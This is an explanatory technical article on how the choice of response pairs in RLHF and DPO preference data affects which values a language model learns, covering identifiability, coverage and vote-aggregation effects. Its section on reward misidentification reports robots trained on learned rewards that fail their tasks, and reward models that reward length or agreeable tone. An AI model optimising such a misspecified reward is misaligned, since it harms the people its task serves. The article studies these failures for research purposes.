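# How the choice of response pairs shown to labelers shapes the values a language model learns

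## How does a choice between two responses change a model?

A preference pair is a set of two responses to the same prompt, which a labeler compares to say which is better. The labeler may be a person or another AI model. Most developers of language models train them partly on large collections of these judgments, which makes the models more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. Pair selection is the rule that a person or algorithm uses to decide which two responses appear in a pair. It limits what a model can learn from the labels, because labelers can only express a preference between the responses they are shown.

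The "values" that a model learns this way are the stances and priorities it shows in its responses, such as which side it takes on a disputed question, when it refuses a request, and whether it puts frankness or kindness first when they conflict. The word does not imply inner experience or refer to the values of humanity at large. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models as fitting a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers.

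### From raw text to a labeled pair

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text, most of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with only pretraining, supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

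Much of that difference comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples and judge responses for InstructGPT, whose SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts. Tülu 3 used around a million examples, most written by other models. SFT affects which pairs labelers see because the fine-tuned model often writes the candidate responses. If SFT has made a kind of answer very unlikely, it will rarely appear in a pair.

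Candidate responses are sampled from a language model. A model in training is a policy, a probability distribution over responses, so sampling twice for the same prompt usually gives two different texts. Raising a setting called temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens more often, which makes the responses more varied. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese language-model project, describes a typical current procedure. The developers took most prompts at random from their supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and sampled four responses to each at a temperature of 1.0. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then acted as the labeler and scored most responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected response.

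Even this simple rule shapes the data. Unless scores tie, it discards two of the four candidates, so the model can't learn from the finer differences between middling answers. For safety prompts, the developers also required a top score above 3 and a gap of at least 1 between the two scores. A safety prompt therefore produced no pair if all four responses earned the same safety score, whether they were equally good or equally bad.

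InstructGPT's developers showed each labeler between four and nine responses to a prompt, asked for a full ranking, and trained on every pair the ranking implied, which gave six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Most of the responses came from their supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models and some from later versions, so labelers could only compare behaviours that one family of models produced.

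Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. These judgments are still noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful, but for the final evaluation they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI labelers' judgments about as useful for training as human ones, while the leading companies still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

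Lambert points out that "chosen" is a relative term. It means only that a labeler preferred the response to the alternative shown with it. The chosen response may still be wrong, since a labeler can rank two answers even when both are false.

Developers then use the labeled pairs to train the model in one of two ways. They can fit a reward model, which learns to score any response, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely, or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Neither is usually the last step now. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the sequence for Tülu 3 and for OLMo 3, a later model from the same institute, as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.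 Other recipes mix preference-based reward models into a final round of reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek R1's did, or train several specialist models and distil them into one. Comparisons are one of several influences on the finished model, and Lambert thinks their main effect is on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the two losses

Both routes usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how labels arise. It supposes that each response has a hidden score and that the labeler's choice depends, with some randomness, on the difference between the two scores:

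$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so we can use the labels to estimate the gap between two responses' scores, but not how good either response is on its own.

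A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer has made way for one that returns a single number. Its developers adjust its parameters, written $\eta$, to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\eta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\eta(x,y_c) - r_\eta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset of labeled pairs, $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one.

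In the reinforcement learning that follows, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high scorers more probable. The objective has a brake in it:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\eta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model from which training began. The average is over the prompts in $D$ and the policy's responses to them. The second term is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how strongly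 this divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. That accuracy depends on the pairs the reward model was trained on, so pair selection also affects how far the policy can safely move from the reference model.

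DPO starts from the same objective. The policy that maximises it has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In words, the best policy takes each response's probability under the reference model and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the response's score. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is out of the question in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the score:

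$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term cancels as soon as one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the policy in training in place of the ideal one, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_c) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big]$$

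Here $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the policy's probability of response $y$ divided by the reference model's, given the same prompt. The logarithm of this ratio measures how far training has raised or lowered the response's probability, and $\beta$ times the logarithm serves as the score.

### One update by hand

A simple reward model might score a response by adding up weights for the features it has. For example, a user asks how to clean a mouldy bathroom, and both responses name a suitable cleaner. One also warns against mixing it with other products, and happens to use a bulleted list. If the current weights are 0.5 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a safety warning and 0 for a list, the response with the warning scores 1.0 and the other scores 0.5. The Bradley–Terry model gives the response with the warning a probability of $\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.62, of being chosen.

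The labeler picks the response with the warning. To reduce the loss, each weight moves by

$$\text{step size} \times (1 - 0.62) \times (\text{feature in chosen} - \text{feature in rejected})$$

The middle factor is the probability that the model had given to the other outcome, so surprising labels cause larger changes. With a step size of 1, the weights move like this:

| Feature | Chosen response | Rejected response | Weight before | Weight after |
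|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Safety warning | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Bulleted list | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The predicted probability for this pair rises from 0.62 to about 0.78. If the labeler had picked the plain response, the factor would have been 0.62, and the weights for the warning and the list would have fallen to about −0.12 and −0.62. The weight on correctness would have stayed at 0.50 with either choice, because both responses were correct and so the difference in correctness was zero.

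In general, when the score is a weighted sum of features, training amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, so whatever the responses have in common has no effect on training. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book.

In the table, the list gained exactly as much as the warning, though the labeler may not have cared about the list at all. Only more pairs, including responses that have one without the other, could show which of the two led to the labeler's choice. A pair can therefore fail because its responses don't differ on the thing that matters, or because they differ on too much else at the same time.

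Some developers build pairs to avoid the second problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of post-training, describes an agent that operates web pages while an automatic checker passes or fails each of its steps. The developers look for two attempts that reached the same page and then took different actions, with one setting a task's priority to "High", as the goal required, and the other setting it to "Low". They pair those two actions and leave out the rest of both attempts. The prompt, the page and the goal are identical, so the label can apply to that single decision.

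DPO has the same structure. Each pair changes the policy's parameters in a direction proportional to

$$\sigma(\hat r_r - \hat r_c)\,\big[g_c - g_r\big]$$

where $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$ are the DPO scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The gradient $g_c$ points in the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the chosen response most steeply, and $g_r$ is the same thing for the rejected response. The bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor in front is large when the policy has the pair the wrong way round. At the very first step the policy and the reference model are identical, every score is zero, and every pair gets the same factor of 0.5. If the two responses open with the same words, those words contribute equal terms to both halves of the bracket and cancel exactly.

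In a real network the cancellation is less exact than in the table. The same sentence contributes differently when it follows different openings, and changing parameters that serve many purposes can alter behaviour that appears in neither response. Lambert also describes preference displacement, in which DPO often lowers the probability of both responses but lowers the rejected one more. The pair determines the contrast that the model learns, but not what the model will say instead of these responses. Some researchers have suggested that the lost probability goes to behaviour outside the training data.

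### Three distributions, one of them about pairs

The making of a preference dataset splits into three parts. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, which introduces an interpretability method for describing such datasets, write the split as a product. In the notation used above, with $\ell$ for the label, it is

$$P(x, y_1, y_2, \ell) = P(x)\cdot P(y_1,y_2\mid x)\cdot P(\ell\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

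A preference dataset depends on the distribution of prompts, the distribution of response pairs for a given prompt, and the distribution of labels for a given pair. Much of the discussion of whose values a model learns concerns the labels: who the labelers are, what instructions they have and how often they disagree. Movva and colleagues illustrate the importance of pair selection, the second factor, with responses that might lean towards secular or traditional values. If both responses in every pair lean the same way, the dataset cannot measure a preference between secular and traditional values, whoever does the labeling.

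Choosing prompts counts as part of pair selection only where it limits the possible pairs, and sometimes it limits them severely. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, and nearly half the prompts in its comparison data asked the model to generate a piece of text. If no prompt raises abortion, a pair is unlikely to contain responses that differ about it, however carefully someone picks among the candidates.

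Five selection strategies are common in research and practice. One dataset can combine several of them because they apply at different points: the prompt, the choice of model that writes the responses, or the choice among finished responses.

Random sampling draws responses independently from a model and shows them to the labeler without further selection. Movva and colleagues call random sampling at high temperature the standard approach.

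Active learning uses what a model has learned so far to choose what to label next. Liu and colleagues treat it as an experimental design problem, aiming to find the comparisons that give the most information about the reward model within a limited labeling budget.

Uncertainty sampling, the most common form of active learning, picks the pairs the current model is least sure about. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, from randomness in the labels, which can make a pair look informative just because its two responses are about equally good.

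Adversarial pairs start with a prompt, such as a disguised harmful request, that a person or program wrote to make the model fail. The two responses may then differ in whether the model failed, a difference that everyday prompts may never reveal.

A cross-model pair contains responses from different models. PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, used 21 models. OLMo 3's DPO data includes 125,000 pairs drawn from a pool of 23 models and judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

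## What happens when the pairs never differ on something that matters?

In the example of the mouldy bathroom, the weight on correctness did not change because both responses were correct. If both responses are correct in every pair of a dataset, more labels won't help determine that weight. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when unlimited data of the kind at hand would determine it. The weight on a feature is not identifiable if the feature never differs within a pair, or if it differs only in step with another feature.

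### An example with three features

Suppose labelers judge responses by their length, courtesy and candour, where candour means telling the user an unwelcome truth plainly. A response's score is a weighted sum of the three, so under the Bradley–Terry model

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(w_L d_L + w_C d_C + w_K d_K\big)$$

Here $w_L$, $w_C$ and $w_K$ are the weights on length, courtesy and candour, and each $d$ is the first response's value on a feature minus the second's.

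If supervised fine-tuning has made the model that writes the responses uniformly evasive, $d_K$ is zero in every pair and the last term vanishes, whatever the weight. Candour weights of 5 and −5 then fit the labels equally well. But with a weight of 5, the reward model gives a frank response a 99% chance of being preferred to an otherwise identical evasive one, and with a weight of −5, a 1% chance.

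Training still gives $w_K$ a value, but that value comes from the training set-up and carries no information about the labelers. Plain gradient descent leaves $w_K$ at its starting value, while adding regularisation, a penalty on large weights, shrinks it towards zero.

Variation in candour is not enough if it always comes with brevity. Suppose the frank response in each pair is one unit shorter than the evasive one, because evasion takes words. Then $d_L = -d_K$, and the labels depend on the two weights only through $w_K - w_L$. If labelers pick the short, frank response 73% of the time, with courtesy equal, this difference must be 1. Many combinations of weights satisfy that:

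| Explanation of the labels | Length weight | Candour weight | Chance that a short, frank response beats a long, evasive one | Chance that a long, frank response beats a short, evasive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers want candour | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Labelers want brevity | −1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Gradient descent from zero | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The three explanations give different predictions only for a comparison that the dataset lacks, so they would all have the same accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source. Gradient descent splits the credit evenly among them, as it did between the safety warning and the bulleted list.

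### The information matrix

The same reasoning works for any number of features. Write $d_i$ for the list of feature differences in pair $i$, and $p_i$ for the probability that the model gives to one of the two outcomes. The Fisher information matrix, which Liu and colleagues set out for this model, measures how much the labels reveal about the weights:

$$I = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}$$

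The outer product $d_i d_i^{\top}$ is a square table that holds the product of every two entries of $d_i$. The factor in front is largest, at 0.25, when the two responses are equally likely to win. To find out how much the data reveal about some combination of weights $v$, we compute

$$v^{\top} I v = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(v\cdot d_i)^2$$

No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if $v \cdot d_i = 0$ for every pair. The weights can then move any distance along $v$ without changing any prediction for these pairs. If the features are ordered as length, courtesy, candour, then $v$ is $(0,0,1)$ when no pair differs in candour, and $(1,0,1)$ when the more candid response is always shorter by the same amount as it is more candid. This doesn't depend on who the labelers are, so a developer who can measure the features can look for such gaps before paying for any labels.

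Pairs that rarely separate two features also give imprecise estimates of their weights. The inverse of the matrix gives the approximate variance of those estimates. Take 100 pairs that differ by one unit in both length and candour, with predicted probabilities near 0.5. If the frank response is shorter in all 100, the labels put no limit on the candour weight. If it is longer in two of them, the weight has a standard error of 0.71. If it is longer in half of them, the standard error is 0.20. Reaching that precision with the frank response longer in only 2% of pairs would take nearly 1,300 labels. Some active learning methods use D-optimal design, which chooses pairs to make the determinant of the original matrix as large as possible.

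### What DPO and online reinforcement learning need

DPO has no list of features to inspect, but it leaves the same kind of freedom. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove that minimising the DPO loss does not constrain how a policy treats responses outside the data. Suppose a policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.2. Halving both leaves their ratio, and therefore the loss, unchanged, and frees another 0.4 of probability for responses that no labeler saw. DPO can therefore lower the probability of both responses in a pair without increasing the loss.

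In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) work out how much of the space of responses a dataset must cover to prevent this. They do so both for offline methods such as DPO, which learn only from a fixed set of labeled pairs, and for online reinforcement learning, in which the policy also learns from its own new responses. They assume that the responses in the pairs came from the reference model.

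DPO needs global coverage, which means that some constant $C$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

for every prompt, every response and every possible policy $\pi$. Since one possible policy puts all its probability on the response that the reference model finds least likely, $C$ can't be smaller than the number of possible responses. For texts of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that number exceeds $10^{200}$. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of its scores on the reference model's responses. With a $C$ of that size, the guarantee is worthless in practice.

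Their counterexample shows what can go wrong without global coverage. There are three possible responses, and the reference model only ever produces two of them. For example, suppose it gives each of those two a probability of 0.5, their true scores are both zero, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy keeps the even split. If DPO underestimates both scores by 0.1, the two probabilities fall to about 0.45 each, and the remaining 0.1 or so can go to the third response. The KL divergence is then infinite, because the reference model gives that response a probability of zero. Real language models give almost no text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the divergence would be very large instead of infinite.

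Online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, meaning that the ratio has to stay below some constant only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This is enough partly because developers usually clip or normalise the reward model's scores, which limits the reward for any response, whereas DPO's implicit score has no upper bound. Online training also computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so a policy that drifts towards strange text is penalised as soon as it produces some. If scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$. The constant for local coverage is never larger than the one for global coverage, though it can still be large.

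Song and colleagues then built a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49. HyPO still did worse than full online reinforcement learning, and they concede that coverage may not explain the whole gap.

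None of this supplies the missing comparisons. The guarantee for online training assumes that the reward model is accurate on average over the reference model's responses. If one response in ten thousand is frank, a badly wrong score for frankness hardly affects that average. Online training can keep the policy's responses close to familiar text, but it can't show how labelers would have judged frank responses.

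### Coverage as overlap

Causal inference has a similar, older requirement called overlap or positivity. To estimate a treatment's effect on a group of people, researchers need data in which people of that kind had some chance of receiving it. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat the prompt and its two responses as the treatment and the label as the outcome. Because no dataset could contain every pair of texts, they replace positivity with latent positivity, which requires that every combination of the features that affect preferences have some chance of appearing.

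If the score is a weighted sum of features, pairs that vary length and pairs that vary candour are enough to predict any mixture of the two. But when features interact, those pairs may not be enough, even if the information matrix has no gaps. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose ideal level is higher in a summary than in creative writing, so pairs from one task can mislead about the other.

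Researchers tested the effect of weak overlap using UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset whose responses are rated for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated the labels from a formula that gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness, then trained reward models on subsets in which the correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0 to 0.9. As the correlation rose, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, while accuracy on pairs where the correlation ran the other way fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The gap between the two accuracies was already 4.8 points when the training ratings were uncorrelated, so correlation in training can't explain all of it, but the gap doubled to 9.8 points at the highest correlation. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so this condition is ordinary in preference data.

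The choice of prompts can also remove overlap. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, labelers judged responses to one set of prompts for helpfulness and responses to a different set for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with synthetic labels for the missing combinations, and trained reward models that took the objective as an input. When each objective appeared only with its own prompts in training, all three of their model designs scored just below 55% accuracy on the missing combinations, such as judging the harmlessness of a response to an everyday request. Accuracy rose as they mixed the prompts across objectives.

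More data of the same kind does not fix such problems. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out that if an AI judge favours long responses and there are no human labels to check it against, additional judgments only make the biased estimate more precise. One of the remedies they propose is partial identification, which reports the whole range of answers that fit the data. For the last column of the table above, the data alone leave the full range from 0 to 1. If we assume that labelers don't dislike candour and don't like length for its own sake, the range narrows to between 0.27 and 0.73.

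### Accurate reward models that reward the wrong thing

Researchers call it causal confusion when a model relies on a feature that accompanies the one that matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates a closely related mistake with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

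In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied how this happens when the reward is learned from comparisons. They worked with simulated robots, so they knew the true reward and could use it to label pairs without error. For each task, they recorded 324 attempts of varying quality, labeled all 52,326 possible pairs, and fitted a small neural network to the labels. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

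| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In each task, the learned reward also scored the failing robot higher than the successful one, so the fault lay in the reward, not the reinforcement learning. The feeding task shows how missing contrasts cause this. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, where the signed and absolute distances to the mouth are the same. The network could therefore use the signed distance, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, instead of the absolute distance, and the robot learned to push the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

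Some obvious remedies failed. A penalty for leaving the training distribution made matters worse. In a preliminary test, the researchers labeled new pairs from the robot's latest behaviour over 50 rounds, which should have supplied some of the missing contrasts, but performance was still poor. Removing irrelevant inputs did help in the reaching task. A running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed was a partial exception. With enough pairs, its learned reward was roughly right.

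Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe the same failure in language reward models, which can learn to reward length or an agreeable tone. Their method penalises a reward model whose scores correlate with features that the developer has listed as shortcuts. The penalty adds an assumption that the labels don't supply, that these features should not affect the score, but it works only if the shortcuts sometimes vary separately from the qualities that matter. If every short response is frank and every long one evasive, penalising the link between score and length will also suppress the reward for frankness.

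### What fills the gap

The best reply to the argument so far is that preference training for a language model starts from a pretrained network, whereas Tien and colleagues started their networks from random values. The labels may leave a direction unconstrained, but the pretrained network already has some tendency in that direction before preference training begins.

If the learned reward gives candour zero weight, the model stays as frank or evasive as it was after supervised fine-tuning rather than becoming neutral. The best policy only reweights the reference model's probabilities, so a frank and an evasive response that are otherwise alike keep the same odds relative to each other.

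A reward model also inherits leanings from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". The same split appeared in the word probabilities of the pretrained models. We'd expect this if few pairs in the preference data set one kind of value against the other. The result also shows that different pretrained models can lead to different values where the preference data leaves a gap, but it doesn't show which values the labelers would have endorsed.

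Models also fill gaps by generalising from the pairs themselves. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 features and drew labeled pairs from only 50 of them. The best response was among the other 50, but both DPO and online reinforcement learning made it more likely because the seen responses varied along all 16 features. When the researchers repeated the test with 500 responses that had no features in common, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses without any information about whether they were good. Kim and colleagues trained a real language model for one step on a single pair. The probability of an unrelated response hardly changed, but an unseen response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely.

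So a model can learn the right lesson from a dataset that omits most responses, provided that the pairs differ in the features that matter. If the pairs never differ in candour, the theory predicts that two developers can train large models on identical pairs and get models that differ in candour. It also predicts that adding more pairs of the same sort won't remove this difference, and that accuracy on held-out pairs won't reveal it. It does not predict that either model will lack candour.

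The theory also takes the list of features as given, but nobody knows that list for a large network. Pairs in which one response admits a mistake in some code may shift how frankly a model talks about a user's business plan, but only if the network represents both as the same trait. A developer could test this by collecting a few hundred pairs that differ in candour and little else, keeping them out of training, and checking whether the reward model ranks them as labelers do.

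## When labelers disagree, can the choice of pairs decide whose view wins?

If labelers never see a pair, their labels give the reward model no direct information about which of its two responses they prefer. When labelers disagree, how often they see each of the other pairs also matters, because a standard reward model gives each response only one score to represent all their views.

### One group of labelers, two winners

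Suppose a user asks about a contested political question. Response A takes a side, response B presents both sides, and response C declines to answer. A majority of the labelers, 55%, rank A first, B second, and C last. The other 45% rank B first, C second, and A last, because they would rather have no answer than a partisan one. Each labeler sees one pair at a time and always picks the response they rank higher.

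A therefore beats B 55% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B always beats C. With A's score fixed at zero, the Bradley–Terry fit depends on the pairs as follows:

| Pairs shown | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 0 | 0.53 | −0.99 | B |
| Only A with B and A with C | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | A |

In the first dataset, the average win rates are 0.725 for B, 0.55 for A and 0.225 for C. B comes first because every labeler prefers it to C. The second dataset leaves out comparisons between B and C, so A comes first and B and C tie. The labelers and responses are the same in both, but reinforcement learning would push the model towards balanced answers with one dataset and partisan answers with the other.

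Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general result that explains the switch. Apart from constants, Bradley–Terry training minimises

$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big)$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the fraction of labels that favour $i$, and the divergence measures how badly the scores predict that fraction. If some set of scores predicts every fraction exactly, every term can be zero, and with enough data the shares stop mattering. If no such scores exist, the fit is more accurate on common pairs at the expense of rare ones.

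*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that such scores exist only if the log-odds of the choices add up to zero around every loop of responses. In the example, the log-odds are 0.20 for A over B, infinite for B over C, and −0.20 for C over A, so no scores fit. The choices can fail this test even when labelers agree on how good each response is. In one of Xing's examples, all labelers value three responses at 2, 1 and 0, and the majority picks the better response in every pair. But the labelers notice the difference between the lower two much more easily than the other differences, and the fitted scores put the second-best response first.

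### Borda count

In a Borda count, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. B gets one point from 55% of the labelers and two from the rest, an average of 1.45. A averages 1.10 and C averages 0.45. These averages are the win rates from the first dataset multiplied by two, the number of opponents.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count whenever something that affects the labels, such as the labeler's identity, is hidden from the reward model. The theorem assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to appear, which is not true of the second dataset above. It also assumes that the number of labels is unlimited and that training can give each response any score, subject to a penalty on large scores.

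A similar result holds when a developer draws both responses independently from a model that writes some responses more often than others. The fitted scores then rank each response by how often it beats the model's typical output. Suppose the model takes a side as often as it sets out both sides. B then gets the highest score if the model declines to answer more than one time in ten, and A does if it declines less often. So random sampling doesn't avoid the problem, and supervised fine-tuning that makes a model less likely to refuse could change which of the other two answers wins.

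In voting theory, A is a Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every other one head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to pick such a candidate among the known defects that RLHF inherits from Borda count. Whether it is a defect here is debatable, since 45% of labelers rank A last and none rank B last. Labelers can also manipulate Borda count. If the 55% pretended to prefer a refusal to a balanced answer, A would win even if all three pairs were shown equally often.

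*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that seems to contradict this: RLHF picks Condorcet winners if only one person labels each pair. But the majority view on each pair is then just that one person's choice. If three different people, chosen at random, each label one pair in the example, B wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time, and A wins both of its comparisons only 30% of the time.

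### How much satisfaction can be lost?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how far training on such labels can fall short of satisfying people on average. They assume that each person gives each response a utility between 0 and 1, and chooses the first of two responses with probability $\sigma(s\,(u_1-u_2))$. A larger $s$ means people more reliably pick the response they value more. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

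Some loss is unavoidable if each person labels only one pair. A small minority might care greatly about one response while everyone else slightly prefers the others, so that every pair splits evenly. Then no method could find the response with the highest average utility. At $s = 4.6$, where people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34.

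Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in their analysis, with Nash learning from human feedback. Instead of fitting scores, Nash learning looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat more than half the time. RLHF and DPO can do much worse than Nash learning, depending on how the developer draws the pairs.

| Setting | Worst case for RLHF and DPO | Worst case for Nash learning at $s = 4.6$ |
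|---|---|---|
| No limit on distance from the reference model, responses drawn independently | At most about 5.5 at $s = 4.6$ | 2.34 |
| Policy kept near the reference model, responses drawn independently | Can grow exponentially with $s$ | 2.34 |
| Policy kept near the reference model, responses drawn as correlated pairs | No upper limit | 2.34 |

The proof for the second setting uses three responses, here called D, E and F. As an illustration, suppose 96% of people value F at 1, D at 0.22 and E at 0, while the other 4% value only E, at 1. D's average utility is about five times E's, and people choose D over E 70% of the time. But suppose the developer draws F 200 times as often as either D or E. Nearly every comparison then includes F, which loses to E 4.9% of the time and to D only 4.6% of the time, so E gets a higher score than D. If the reference model almost never writes F, the KL penalty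 keeps F rare, and training favors E over D.

This construction works only if the pairs look very different from the reference model's own output, as they might if other models wrote the responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the reference model writes the responses.

Nash learning avoids this dependence because it uses the win rate for each pair and ignores how often the pair appeared. Every pair still needs some chance of appearing, and rare pairs make the result less accurate. In the political example, Nash learning would choose A with either dataset, which gives 45% of the labelers the answer they like least.

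### Near-duplicate responses

Showing every pair equally often isn't neutral either, because the result depends on which responses are on the list. Suppose the list includes nine lightly reworded versions of A instead of one, and labelers split evenly between any two of them. Nine in ten of B's comparisons are now with a version of A, which B beats 45% of the time, and only one in ten is with C. B's average win rate falls to 50.5%, just below the 51% of each version of A.

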